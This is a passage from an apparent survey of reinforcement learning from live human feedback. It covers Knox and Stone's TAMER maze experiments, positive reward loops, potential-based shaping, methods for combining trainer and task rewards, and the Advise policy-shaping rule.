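The maximum is over the actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The rule sets the value of a cell to the predicted approval for the best action there, plus the discounted value of the cell it leads to. Knox and Stone gave the algorithm a map of the maze, so it could apply the rule to all 30 cells about 40 times per move. The robot adjusted its plan within a few moves of any change in the reward model. Because its planning was nearly perfect, if it didn't go to the water, the cause was probably the objective it was maximising.

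Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to five discount factors (γ). After excluding faulty records and trainers who had given almost no feedback, they had 10 trainers at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1. Robots did worse as γ rose. Significantly fewer reached the water all five times at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.0006). The difference from γ = 0 was also significant at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325) but not at 0.7 (p = 0.4444), though with groups this small the test could miss a moderate effect.

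At every discount factor (γ), the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to scolding than any that did. The ratio that separated the two groups fell as γ rose, so more far-sighted robots failed at lower ratios of praise to scolding. Trainers seem to have noticed that praise wasn't working. All the trainers at γ = 0 gave more praise than scolding, while most at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 did the opposite. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

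Knox and Stone then searched all 42 final reward models for loops with a positive total reward. They found at least one in 35 of the models (83 per cent), even though the trainers wanted a fast robot and were paid to produce one. A robot that maximised return at γ = 1 under any of these 35 models would never have gone to the water. Half of the trainers who mostly scolded also created such a loop. The seven trainers who created none all gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of scolding.

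### Short-sighted agents

A programmer could eliminate positive circuits by making every reward negative, so that the agent heads quickly for the goal to end the penalties. Knox and Stone reject this remedy because it works only if every ending is a success. For example, a lander that loses points for every moment in the air can stop the losses by crashing.

Making the agent myopic is more practical. At γ = 0, the robot compares only the approval it expects for its next move, so the total praise a loop would earn doesn't affect its choice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier paper on the same experiments, Knox and Stone note that TAMER at γ = 0 had also worked in tasks without a goal state, such as Tetris and cart pole.

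The drawback of a myopic agent is that the trainer has to do all the planning. A far-sighted agent could learn from a single reward at the goal, because value iteration spreads the value of that reward back through the maze. A myopic agent learns nothing about the earlier moves from that reward, so the trainer has to show approval for the right move in each part of the maze. The agent then learns which moves the trainer approved of but not that they were meant to reach the goal, so it has no basis for finding another route if someone blocks the usual one.

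### Sending the agent back to the start

A different remedy lets the agent be far-sighted. Knox and Stone made the maze a continuing task by sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water. Reaching the water then led to another trip, on which the robot could earn more praise.

In the example with 19 praised steps, a robot that repeats the trip forever earns 1 per step. Its return at γ = 0.99 is 100, compared with 50 for the loop, so repeating the trip is the better policy. More generally, if a generous trainer adds a constant c to the reward for every step, the return from every policy in a continuing task rises by c/(1 − γ), and the order of the policies stays the same. In an episodic task, the same constant favours policies that take longer to finish. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, an endless loop gains 50, while a 19-step trip to the goal gains 8.7.

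This protects the agent only against a trainer's general tendency to give too much praise. If the trainer gives more praise per step for a loop than for the trip to the water, a far-sighted robot will still choose the loop.

Knox and Stone repeated the live experiment with the continuing task and 107 trainers. The robots now did about equally well at all discount factors below 1. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 steps, the best result of any group, compared with 12 of 23 at γ = 1. This difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.0574), and no other pair of groups differed significantly. Without discounting (γ = 1), any endless stream of praise adds up to infinity, so the robot has no sound way to compare two such streams.

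Praise also stopped doing harm. At γ = 0.9 and below, robots that received a higher ratio of praise to scolding tended to do better. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first success in training a far-sighted agent by live human reward.

They then tested whether far-sighted robots had learned more than a list of approved moves. They started the robots that had reached the water five times from each of ten cells that were not on the shortest route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten cells, and robots with lower discount factors did so less often. Some robots may have visited these cells more often than others did during training, which could explain part of the difference.

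In a second test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way within 100 steps. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, but none did at γ = 0 or 0.7. The myopic robots had learned the route their trainers approved, which didn't help them reach the water once it was blocked.

### When the agent cannot plan everywhere

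VI-TAMER can update the value of every state between moves only because the maze has 30 cells. For a lander with millions of states, an algorithm can update only some of the values in that time. Most update states near the agent, since it is likely to visit those next. Q-learning and Sarsa, for example, update the states the agent passes through.

To test whether far-sighted learning still works under this restriction, Knox and Stone built a second algorithm, aVI-TAMER. It repeatedly simulates routes of up to 40 steps from the robot's current position and updates only the values along them. They compared the two algorithms in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, with 22 trainers for VI-TAMER and 19 for aVI-TAMER. Each session now lasted until the robot had reached the water ten times or taken 450 steps. Far fewer robots reached the water ten times with aVI-TAMER than with VI-TAMER (p = 0.0001).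 Half of the VI-TAMER robots had reached the water at least once by step 70, while half of the aVI-TAMER robots had done so by step 250.

Knox and Stone suspect that praise again caused the trouble. All values start at zero, and a generous trainer pushes the values of familiar cells above that. Cells the robot has never been near stay at zero, so the robot tends to stay where it has already earned praise. The trainer can't correct this by praising moves near the water, because the robot never gets there. Knox and Stone compared the values that both algorithms computed from the same recordings, and the pattern fitted this explanation.

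Setting all initial values high would make unfamiliar cells attractive, so the robot would explore. Knox and Stone warn that a robot exploring the whole maze would often act against its trainer's feedback and so seem unresponsive. They expected this to frustrate, exhaust and confuse trainers, but did not test it. If they are right, an impatient trainer would have trouble with the exploration that leads the robot to the water.

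With aVI-TAMER, the continuing task was no better overall than the episodic one, in which another 18 people trained robots. There was weak evidence that the continuing task made good behaviour last longer. Of the robots that completed the route in the fewest possible steps, seven of nine in the episodic task later went back to worse routes, compared with four of 11 in the continuing task (p = 0.0923).

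The continuing version did help in mountain car, where Knox and Stone reused the 19 recorded reward models and Sarsa. Cars reached the flag sooner than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by an average of 153 steps at γ = 0.99. But performance was best at γ = 0.7 and very poor above 0.9, so making the task continuing reduced the damage from generous feedback but did not make far-sighted learning work with this algorithm.

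### A pit on the way

In the episodic maze with only one exit, trainers can succeed by the crude method of scolding every move, because the robot ends the scolding soonest by reaching the water. Knox and Stone removed this option by adding a black pit closer to the start than the water, so a robot that is only scolded does best to jump into the pit.

This experiment compared both algorithms in both versions of the task, again at γ = 0.99, with 14 to 16 trainers in each of the four groups. In the continuing version, falling into the pit also sent the robot back to the start. VI-TAMER did much better in the continuing version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times). This is stronger evidence that the continuing version helps than the comparison between the first two live experiments, because Knox and Stone ran those at different times with different groups of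 people.

In the episodic version, aVI-TAMER reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER (p = 0.0365), although it was the weaker planner. Knox and Stone suggest that it was less likely to find the positive circuits. A weaker planner may therefore serve the trainer better when the objective is wrong.

They recommend myopic agents for practical use because most real tasks are too large for an algorithm that updates every state. For further research, they recommend far-sighted learning in continuing tasks. Their experiments cover one small maze and the mountain car task, with simple reward models instead of deep networks, so the results don't show which discount factor suits a deep network trained by human reward.

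### Why trainers keep praising

Trainers may be generous partly because of how they feel about the agent. In Eggers and colleagues' experiment with the cute and the plain robot face, people rated the faces 4.0 and 2.79 out of 5 for cuteness. Many participants encouraged both robots, and one remarked that the robot was "trying his best". Cuteness may not have made participants more generous, but even with the plain face, their ratio of praise to criticism was far above 0.63. In the frog experiment, all the trainers without positive circuits had ratios below that. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a plain face alone seems unlikely to make trainers strict enough for a far-sighted agent.

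*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) argues for another explanation: people use praise to tell a learner that an action was correct, and expect it to understand this. A trainer who thinks this way has no reason to check whether the rewards around a loop add up to more than zero.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea with virtual dogs that had to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each judged single moves by 24 different dogs, on a scale from −1 for a mild shock to +1 for treats. The researchers then added up each person's rewards for a six-step loop that led along the path and back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of +1.20, so their feedback had made the loop rewarding. When asked directly, 92 per cent said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed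 by four rounds of praise than nothing at all.

About half of the participants praised correct moves and scolded incorrect ones. Most of the others praised any step along the path, even one leading away from the house, so the dog could keep earning praise by walking back and forth.

In the second experiment, 37 people watched a single dog over eight days of the game. The dog appeared to learn from their feedback, but its moves were scripted. On the last day, it walked the six-step loop, and 24 of the 37 people still gave it feedback that was positive in total. People gave less praise for correct steps as the dog improved, but they still gave some.

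*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended the period of perfect behaviour to seven days. The average total for the loop fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Fading praise may therefore eventually remove some loops with a positive total, but only if the learner first behaves perfectly, which a learner already going in circles never does.

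Ho and colleagues also had 180 people train dogs that really learned. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, while two treated each signal as information about which action was correct. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated praise as information learned the whole task, including going into the house. The other four went up and down the path collecting praise. The result was similar when the dogs stopped making random exploratory moves.

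People gave the dogs that exploited their praise at least as much of it for correct steps as they gave the other dogs. This is compatible with the frog experiment, in which trainers of far-sighted robots scolded more, because the two experiments measured different things. A trainer can scold a dog for turning back and still praise it each time it walks the right way. If the praise outweighs the scolding, the dog still gains reward overall by walking in a loop.

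The reward-maximising dogs could still be taught. Simulated trainers taught all six algorithms by rewarding only the final step into the house and punishing moves into the garden or back along the path. People rarely find this strategy, which requires withholding praise while the learner does most of the task correctly. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, people generally do poorly when they train agents by giving numerical rewards directly. It proposes that algorithms should learn to adapt to the way people give feedback, starting with established kinds of feedback such as comparisons and demonstrations.

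## Adding a trainer's reward to the task reward

TAMER agents and the robot frog received reward only from their trainers. Many tasks also have a programmed task reward, and an agent can learn from both. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes the two signals as complementary. The task reward defines the best behaviour, so it is never wrong, but it often carries little information. In mountain car, for example, the agent loses one point for each step, whether or not the step helps. A trainer can judge each action almost at once, but makes mistakes, gets bored and may accept low standards.

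The simplest way to use both signals is to add them. The agent then learns from R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the trainer's reward, while the programmer still judges its performance by R alone. This method, called reward shaping, is meant to speed up learning, but the policy that maximizes R + F may not maximize R.

### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no punishment on the rest.

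The encyclopedia article *Reward hacking* quotes their remark that circles of a certain radius are also physically very stable on a bicycle. The agent's riding was therefore stable and well rewarded, but it did not reach the goal. A program gave these rewards, but a trainer who praises the agent whenever it moves toward the goal and ignores it whenever it moves away also lets it earn net reward by going in circles.

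### Making loops worthless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is a number the programmer assigns to each state, higher for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the discounted potential of s′ minus the potential of s.

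Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the goal. Moving from distance 5 to distance 4 earns −4 − (−5) = +1, and moving back earns −5 − (−4) = −1, so the round trip earns nothing. If a trainer instead gives +1 for the approach and 0 for the retreat, each round trip earns 1, and an agent that goes back and forth 100 times collects 100. Course slides from Brown University (2024) state that, in the undiscounted case, the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero.

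From distance 5, the extra rewards on the way to the goal total Φ(goal) − Φ(start) = 0 − (−5) = 5 by any route, because each potential in between is added once and subtracted once. A detour earns no more extra reward than the direct path, so the extra reward doesn't change which route is best.

With discounting, an agent can earn extra reward by moving in a loop, but no more than it would earn by standing still. At γ = 0.9, moving from distance 5 to distance 4 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, and moving back earns 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5. The return from the two moves is 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Standing still at distance 5 earns 0.5 per step, so its return over two steps is also 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.

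The result of Ng and colleagues can also be written in terms of action values. Under the best policy, the new value of each action is the old one minus the potential of the state:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. If the programmer could set Φ(s) to the true value of each state under the best policy, the new action values would be advantages, which are 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. Even a myopic agent could then act well, because the immediate reward R + F would on average show how good each action is in the long run. In practice, nobody knows the true values in advance, so the programmer has to use a rough guess, such as the distance to the goal.

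Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent given this kind of shaping reward makes the same updates as an agent that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its action values. Experience gradually corrects starting values, so a poor potential slows learning without changing which policy is best. The proof covers agents that keep a table of values. With deep networks, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adding the same constant to every potential can make shaping work better, although in theory it should make no difference.

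### Why live feedback seldom qualifies

The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, is bounded, and stays fixed during learning. It also requires either discounting or that every policy eventually ends the episode. Knox and Stone point out that undiscounted mountain car fails this last condition because some policies never reach the flag.

If a task can end in several ways, the potential Φ must be the same, usually 0, at every ending. Suppose a maze has two exits five squares apart, and the task reward is 3 points higher at exit B than at exit A. If Φ is minus the distance to exit A and γ = 1, the agent gets 5 more points of extra reward for leaving by A than by B. This outweighs the 3 points of task reward, so the agent learns to take the wrong exit. Setting Φ to 0 at both exits removes the difference in extra reward.

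A trainer's feedback meets few of these conditions. To produce potential-based rewards, the trainer would have to take back the reward they gave for approaching the goal whenever the agent moved away from it. This is unlikely because trainers tend to praise more than they scold. Trainers also judge actions rather than states, so the right move in a bad position may earn as much praise as the right move in a good one.

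Knox and Stone tried to turn feedback into a potential by giving each state the highest approval that a trainer's TAMER model Ĥ predicted there. This method had the least influence on learning of the eight they tested for combining such a model with the task reward. They concluded that feedback helps compare actions in a given state but gives little information about which states are better. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use such information.

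Trainers also change their standards during training, as in the virtual-dog experiment. If γ = 1 and a programmer doubles every potential during training, an agent can lose 1 by moving from distance 4 to distance 5 before the change, then gain 2 by moving back after it. The agent ends up where it started, with a net gain of 1.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a changing potential is safe if each reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. If the doubling happens during the first move, that move earns −10 − (−4) = −6, and the return earns −8 − (−10) = +2. The total is −4, the same as the agent would have received for standing still. A trainer who gives rewards by pressing a key cannot be expected to track the old and new potentials, though a program can.

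The guarantee is even weaker if the potential depends on the agent's current policy, as a trainer's standards seem to. According to the 2026 survey, the theorem then applies only to a larger problem, in which the learner's state is part of the world's state. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the original task stays the same. The survey counts 21 methods whose extra rewards change, and none of them uses live human feedback. But the survey isn't exhaustive, and other researchers have added a trainer's reward to a task reward.

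### Four ways to combine the signals

For their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone chose the TAMER models of two of the 19 people who had trained mountain car agents. One trainer's results were typical and the other's were the best. A Sarsa agent practised for 500 episodes using the task reward and one of these fixed models. Four of the eight ways of combining the model with the task reward worked well.

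The unsuccessful combinations included giving the agent the predicted approval as an extra input and training its value estimates to match the predictions before practice began. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) repeated the four successful combinations in mountain car and also tried them in cart pole, with a model that one of its authors had trained. The table gives results for each technique at the best tested value of β, the weight of the trainer's model.

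| Technique | How the agent uses predicted approval | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from R + βĤ | Better than Sarsa alone | No significant difference from Sarsa alone |
| Q augmentation | Uses Q + βĤ both to choose and to learn | Better than Sarsa alone | Better than Sarsa or the trainer's model alone |
| Action biasing | Uses Q + βĤ only to choose | Better than Sarsa or the trainer's model alone | Same, and better than Q augmentation |
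| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, and otherwise chooses as usual | Better than Sarsa or the trainer's model alone | Same, and better than Q augmentation |

For example, a car might value accelerating left at −50 and right at −52, while the model of the trainer predicts approval of −1 for left and +1 for right. With β = 10, action biasing compares −60 with −42, so the car goes right. It still learns from the task reward of −1 for that step. With reward shaping, it would learn from −1 + 10 = 9, which would also affect its estimates for earlier steps.

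Reward shaping did worst of the four techniques, although it was the method researchers had mostly suggested for combining human feedback with a task reward, perhaps because both look like rewards. Action biasing and control sharing did best and were also less sensitive to the choice of β, which matters because a programmer usually can't test many values first. Knox and Stone concluded that the agent should use a trainer's model to guide which actions it tries and the task reward to estimate values.

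The agent's initial estimates also mattered. Sarsa alone did best when all action values started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step loses the agent a point. With a trainer's help, pessimistic starting values of about −120 nearly always worked better. With optimistic values, the estimates for the trainer's favoured actions fall as soon as the agent tries them, so untried actions, still at 0, look better. If the estimates start at −120, those for good actions rise as the agent tries them.

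### After the trainer leaves

In those comparisons, the trainer had finished before the agent began to learn from the task reward. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, let the agent learn from the trainer's feedback and the task reward at the same time. They compared reward shaping with action biasing in 120 training sessions. Two of the authors acted as trainers, giving feedback for ten episodes after the agent had practised alone for 0, 20 or 60. The agent then continued until it had completed 500 episodes.

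Both techniques improved the agent's driving at first, but with reward shaping, performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer's departure and took about another 100 to recover. With action biasing, agents did significantly better than Sarsa alone at every starting time, both over the whole run and in the last 100 episodes. Their average scores over the whole run were between −98 and −104, compared with −131 to −162 for reward shaping.

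According to Knox and colleagues, the collapse happens because each action value in reward shaping includes all the approval the agent expects to collect later, discounted at the same rate as the task reward. This task had no discounting, so the agent was vulnerable to positive circuits. The effect is delayed because the agent needs many updates to carry these sums back from state to state. Action biasing counts only the approval for the next action, as if the trainer's reward had a discount factor of 0 and the task reward had a discount factor of 1. The same myopia protected the robot frog from positive circuits, but here it applies only to the trainer's reward.

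Action biasing also worked well with badly flawed feedback. Some of the trainers' models, used without the task reward, would have kept the car circling forever from some starting points. Agents that combined these models with the task reward scored between −99 and −103, almost the same as agents with sound models. A circling car loses a point at every step, so the agent's estimate of the value of circling falls until it outweighs the trainer's bias.

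The trainers were experts who knew the algorithms, and they taught only one task. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how the two techniques use the same kind of feedback, but it doesn't show how well ordinary trainers would do with either.

### Fading out the trainer's influence

If the trainer's reward always keeps its full weight, the agent keeps optimising for two objectives. In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone therefore multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode for reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing. The weight fell to half its initial value after 34 episodes and to 13 per cent after 100. They kept the weight constant for Q augmentation.

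A fixed schedule doesn't suit a trainer who can step in at any time, so for simultaneous learning the weight has to rise again when feedback arrives. Knox and Stone made it depend on how recently the trainer had taught the agent in similar situations. The algorithm keeps a trace eᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature of the state and action. A trace rises when the trainer gives training while its feature is active, and shrinks at every step without training. The weight is the average trace, with more active features counting for more:

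β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, scaled between 0 and 1, and c is the maximum weight. If two features have strengths of 1 and 0.5 and traces of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted average of the traces is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. With c = 100, the trainer's weight is 60. In a part of the task that the trainer has never commented on, the traces are near 0 and the agent relies on the task reward.

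The gradual rise lets a trainer who joins late see and criticise the policy the agent has already learned. If the influence rose too slowly, the trainer would see no response, so Knox and Stone tried to balance these two concerns. They also warned that control sharing can make an agent switch abruptly between two policies, which makes it hard for a trainer to tell which action to criticise.

They tested this system with action biasing and control sharing in mountain car and cart pole, with three training sessions in each condition. The average results were better than those of Sarsa alone throughout, and early training helped more than late training, but there were too few sessions to establish statistical significance. A session took about 8 minutes in mountain car and 15 in cart pole, after which the agent continued alone. An impatient trainer could therefore leave early, and the agent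 would gradually return to the task reward. In the experiment with Setapen, the weight also fell to about a tenth over 100 episodes, yet reward shaping still collapsed, so fading at this speed doesn't prevent failure with every combination method.

### Shaping that adapts during training

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that one technique is best for every trainer. They suggested that techniques acting directly on the agent's choices may be better only when the trainer makes few mistakes and has enough influence. Their algorithm gives each of Knox and Stone's four techniques a score and uses one technique per episode, usually one with a high score. It then moves the scores towards the task reward the agent earned in that episode. Scores move further for techniques that would probably have produced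 the same actions, so one episode provides information about all four.

Yu and colleagues tried this with real and simulated trainers in cart pole and a small version of Pac-Man, and found it effective in both tasks. In the simulations, they modelled limited patience as a lower probability that the trainer would give guidance at any step, and errors as a lower probability that the guidance would be correct. An impatient simulated trainer therefore gave feedback less often, but its feedback was no more short-sighted. Even in the small Pac-Man game, one run took real people an average of an hour and a half. Yu and colleagues set the default rate of guidance to one step in a hundred so that people would need to pay less attention.

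More recent methods change the extra reward itself. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk et al., 2025) sets the potential of each state to the agent's current estimate of its value, so the potential improves as the agent learns. *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang et al., 2025) uses a separate "teacher" program to adjust the weights of several extra rewards to the agent's current ability. The first method bases its extra reward on potentials, an approach proved to preserve the best policy. The second can react to signs that the extra reward is doing harm, but has no such proof. None of the methods the survey counts both adjusts its extra reward to measured performance and guarantees that the best policy stays exactly the same.

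Forbes and colleagues (2025) developed ADOPS, a method for correcting extra rewards that do not have the potential form. It uses the agent's own estimates of how good each action is for the task. If an action looks worse than the agent's usual behaviour, ADOPS lowers its extra reward until the combined value is worse too. If the action looks at least as good, ADOPS can raise the extra reward. They designed it for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for exploring, and it worked in the difficult exploration game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A trainer's misplaced praise poses a similar problem, but ADOPS relies on value estimates that are poor early in training, when a trainer's help is most useful.

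Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from preferences between pieces of behaviour, which they get from a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. Their algorithm periodically updates the potential and recalculates the extra rewards in stored experience. If it recalculates both potentials in each reward, the agent faces a series of problems that each have the form the guarantee requires. Updating only the potential of the state entered would break the cancellation that stops the agent from gaining extra reward by going round in loops. The survey has not verified that the whole method keeps its guarantee.

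### Faster learning or different behaviour

A permanent extra reward that is not potential-based may still leave the best policy unchanged if it is small. Suppose an agent on a straight track loses one task point per step, and a trainer adds a fixed reward for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. With γ = 1, a round trip of one step forward and one step back loses two task points. If the trainer's reward is 1, the agent still loses 1 point overall per round trip, so going straight to the goal remains best. If the reward is 3, the agent gains 1 point per round trip, so its best policy is to keep moving back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

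If the extra reward is potential-based, or the trainer's influence fades to zero, the task reward alone determines which policy is best. In either case, a short-sighted trainer who scolds the mountain car for rolling back only delays learning, provided that the agent keeps exploring and has enough time to correct the mistake. Fading also removes influences that the trainer would have wanted to keep. A trainer may prefer a smooth climb to a quick one, but the ordinary mountain car reward depends only on the number of steps, so the agent has no incentive to keep climbing smoothly after the trainer's influence fades. To make the preference last, the programmer has to include it in the task reward, which changes the best policy.

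Even temporary guidance can change what an agent learns in a limited time. Knox and Stone ran Sarsa without a trainer's help for 1,000 episodes, twice the usual number. Its average score over the last 100 episodes was −102.8 with optimistic starting values and −98.8 with pessimistic ones. Nearly all the pessimistic combinations that had beaten Sarsa at 500 episodes had already scored better than this. All these agents had the same best possible policy, but those with a trainer's help came closer to it.

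## Telling the agent which action to take

Many of Sophie's trainers used rewards to tell it what to do next. Action advice lets a trainer give such directions openly. The agent takes the action the trainer names and learns from the task reward as usual. The advice adds no reward, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a cycle of actions to earn the trainer's approval. Bad advice can still do harm, because the agent learns little about actions the trainer never lets it try.

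Researchers use the term "policy shaping" for methods that influence the choice of action in this way. These methods can also use approval and disapproval, if the algorithm treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best.

### The Advise rule

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm of this kind, called Advise, in 2013. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a count Δ, the number of times the trainer has said "right" minus the number of times the trainer has said "wrong". The programmer also supplies C, the assumed probability that any one of these labels is correct. The probability that the action is right is then

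C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the action is as likely to be right as wrong before the trainer comments. Each label is correct with probability C and incorrect with probability 1 − C, whether the action is right or wrong. A "right" label and a "wrong" label therefore cancel, so three "right" labels and one "wrong" label count the same as two "right" labels.

For Δ = 2 and C = 0.8, the rule gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. For C = 0.6, it gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. At C = 0.5 the trainer is guessing, and the rule gives 0.5 however many labels there are.

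Advise multiplies these probabilities by the agent's own and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose only one of two actions, left and right, is correct, and the agent's own policy gives left 0.7 and right 0.3. After two net approvals for right at C = 0.8, the products are 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for left and 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for right, so the agent goes right with probability 0.87. At C = 0.6, the same two approvals raise that probability only to 0.49.

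Griffith and colleagues took the agent's own probabilities from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. An action's probability is the chance that it has the highest value. As the agent gains experience, it becomes more confident in its choices and harder for the trainer to overrule. If the agent gave left a probability of 0.99, two net approvals for right at C = 0.8 would raise the probability of right only from 0.01 to 0.14.

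"Policy Shaping: Integrating Human Feedback with Reinforcement Learning" compares Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer. Scores are on a scale where 0 is the performance of an agent without a trainer and 1 is the highest possible reward. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while action biasing scored 0.58 and 0.16. With labels on half the actions, 80 per cent of them correct, Advise did better than action biasing in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). In a larger Frogger game, Advise still helped with the same setting of C, the assumed probability that a label is correct. The other three methods made almost no difference because their weights needed tuning again for the larger game.

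In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Advise with 26 people, setting C to 0.7. Everyone labelled the same recorded Pac-Man moves, and agents then used the labels while practising for 1,000 games. On one of the two boards, agents averaged 413 points with people's labels, 372 with a simulated trainer's and 354 with none. The simulated trainer knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as wrong, whereas people accepted several ways of winning.

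The participants stayed silent about 30 per cent of the time. Agents did better when they counted silence as approval, even when the trainers had been told that silence would count as criticism. But the recorded moves were better than random ones, so an agent that counted every recorded move as good also had an advantage. The result may therefore be due as much to the recordings as to what people mean by silence.

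### Trusting the trainer too much or too little

If C is too high, the agent gives too much weight to the trainer's mistakes. Two net approvals from a trainer who is right 60 per cent of the time should give an action a probability of 0.69, but at C = 0.95 they give it 0.997. At C = 1, a single mistaken "wrong" reduces the probability of a good action to 0. Only a later "right" from the trainer can then bring the action back, because the agent's own experience is multiplied by 0.

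Overestimating the reliability of feedback is less dangerous when feedback is frequent, since correct labels soon outnumber mistaken ones. Griffith and colleagues gave agents labels on half their actions, and each label had a 0.8 probability of being correct. Agents that assumed a probability of 1.0 learned faster than agents that assumed 0.8, while agents that assumed 0.55 learned about as slowly as those without feedback. Griffith and colleagues still warn that assuming too high a value can leave the agent with a poor policy if feedback is rare.

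The damage was clearer in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), which trained Pac-Man agents with simulated trainers whose true reliability was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents that assumed a reliability of 0.8 learned poorly whenever that was wrong. Other agents estimated each trainer's reliability during training, by comparing that trainer's labels with other trainers' labels and with the agent's own experience. These agents did well at all four levels, but when the true reliability was 0.8, the agents that assumed 0.8 did better.

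A single value of C poorly describes a short-sighted trainer, who may be right about most of the mountain car's climb but wrong every time the car needs to roll back. Advise treats each label as independent evidence, so five disapprovals of rolling back at C = 0.8 reduce its probability to about 0.001, even if all five come from the same misunderstanding. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

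An agent that trusts good advice too little loses much of its benefit. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* describes an experiment in which one of its authors advised an agent that had to cross a frozen lake of 144 squares without falling into a hole. The adviser could see the whole map and graded about a tenth of the squares from bad to good before the agent began. The researchers then told the agent how uncertain these grades were. In 10,000 attempts, the agent reached the goal about 9,770 times with no stated uncertainty, 3,490 times with an uncertainty of 0.6 and 1,130 times with 0.8. Without advice, it succeeded about 700 times. From 0.6 upwards, the advantage over the unadvised agent was no longer statistically significant, although the adviser's knowledge of the map had not changed.

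### Advice compared with evaluation

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared how people give advice with how they give evaluations. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each helped one mountain car agent. Ten could approve or disapprove of the agent's latest action, adding 1 to its reward or subtracting 1. The other ten could tell it to accelerate left or right, and it obeyed. The researchers explained the solution to everyone beforehand, including the need to back up and build momentum. Participants had half a second to respond at each step, but could adjust this time. They stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they were tired of helping.

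Advisers were right about twice as often as evaluators (p < 0.001). They also gave input on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). They responded on nearly twice as large a share of the steps on which they could have responded, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. They conclude that advisers were willing to help for longer, though they compared steps rather than minutes. Most people in both groups were content with the time they had spent.

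Delays in trainers' responses may explain much of the difference in accuracy between advisers and evaluators. In mountain car, the best action usually stays the same for many steps, so the advice "left" is often still correct if it arrives one step late. An untrained agent changes its action almost at random, so a late "wrong" may be applied to an action the trainer would have approved. Consistent with this, advisers made most of their mistakes in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while evaluators made mistakes everywhere.

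The gap might therefore be smaller in a task whose best action changes at every step. It might also be smaller with an algorithm such as TAMER or COACH, which allows for reaction time when it assigns feedback to actions.

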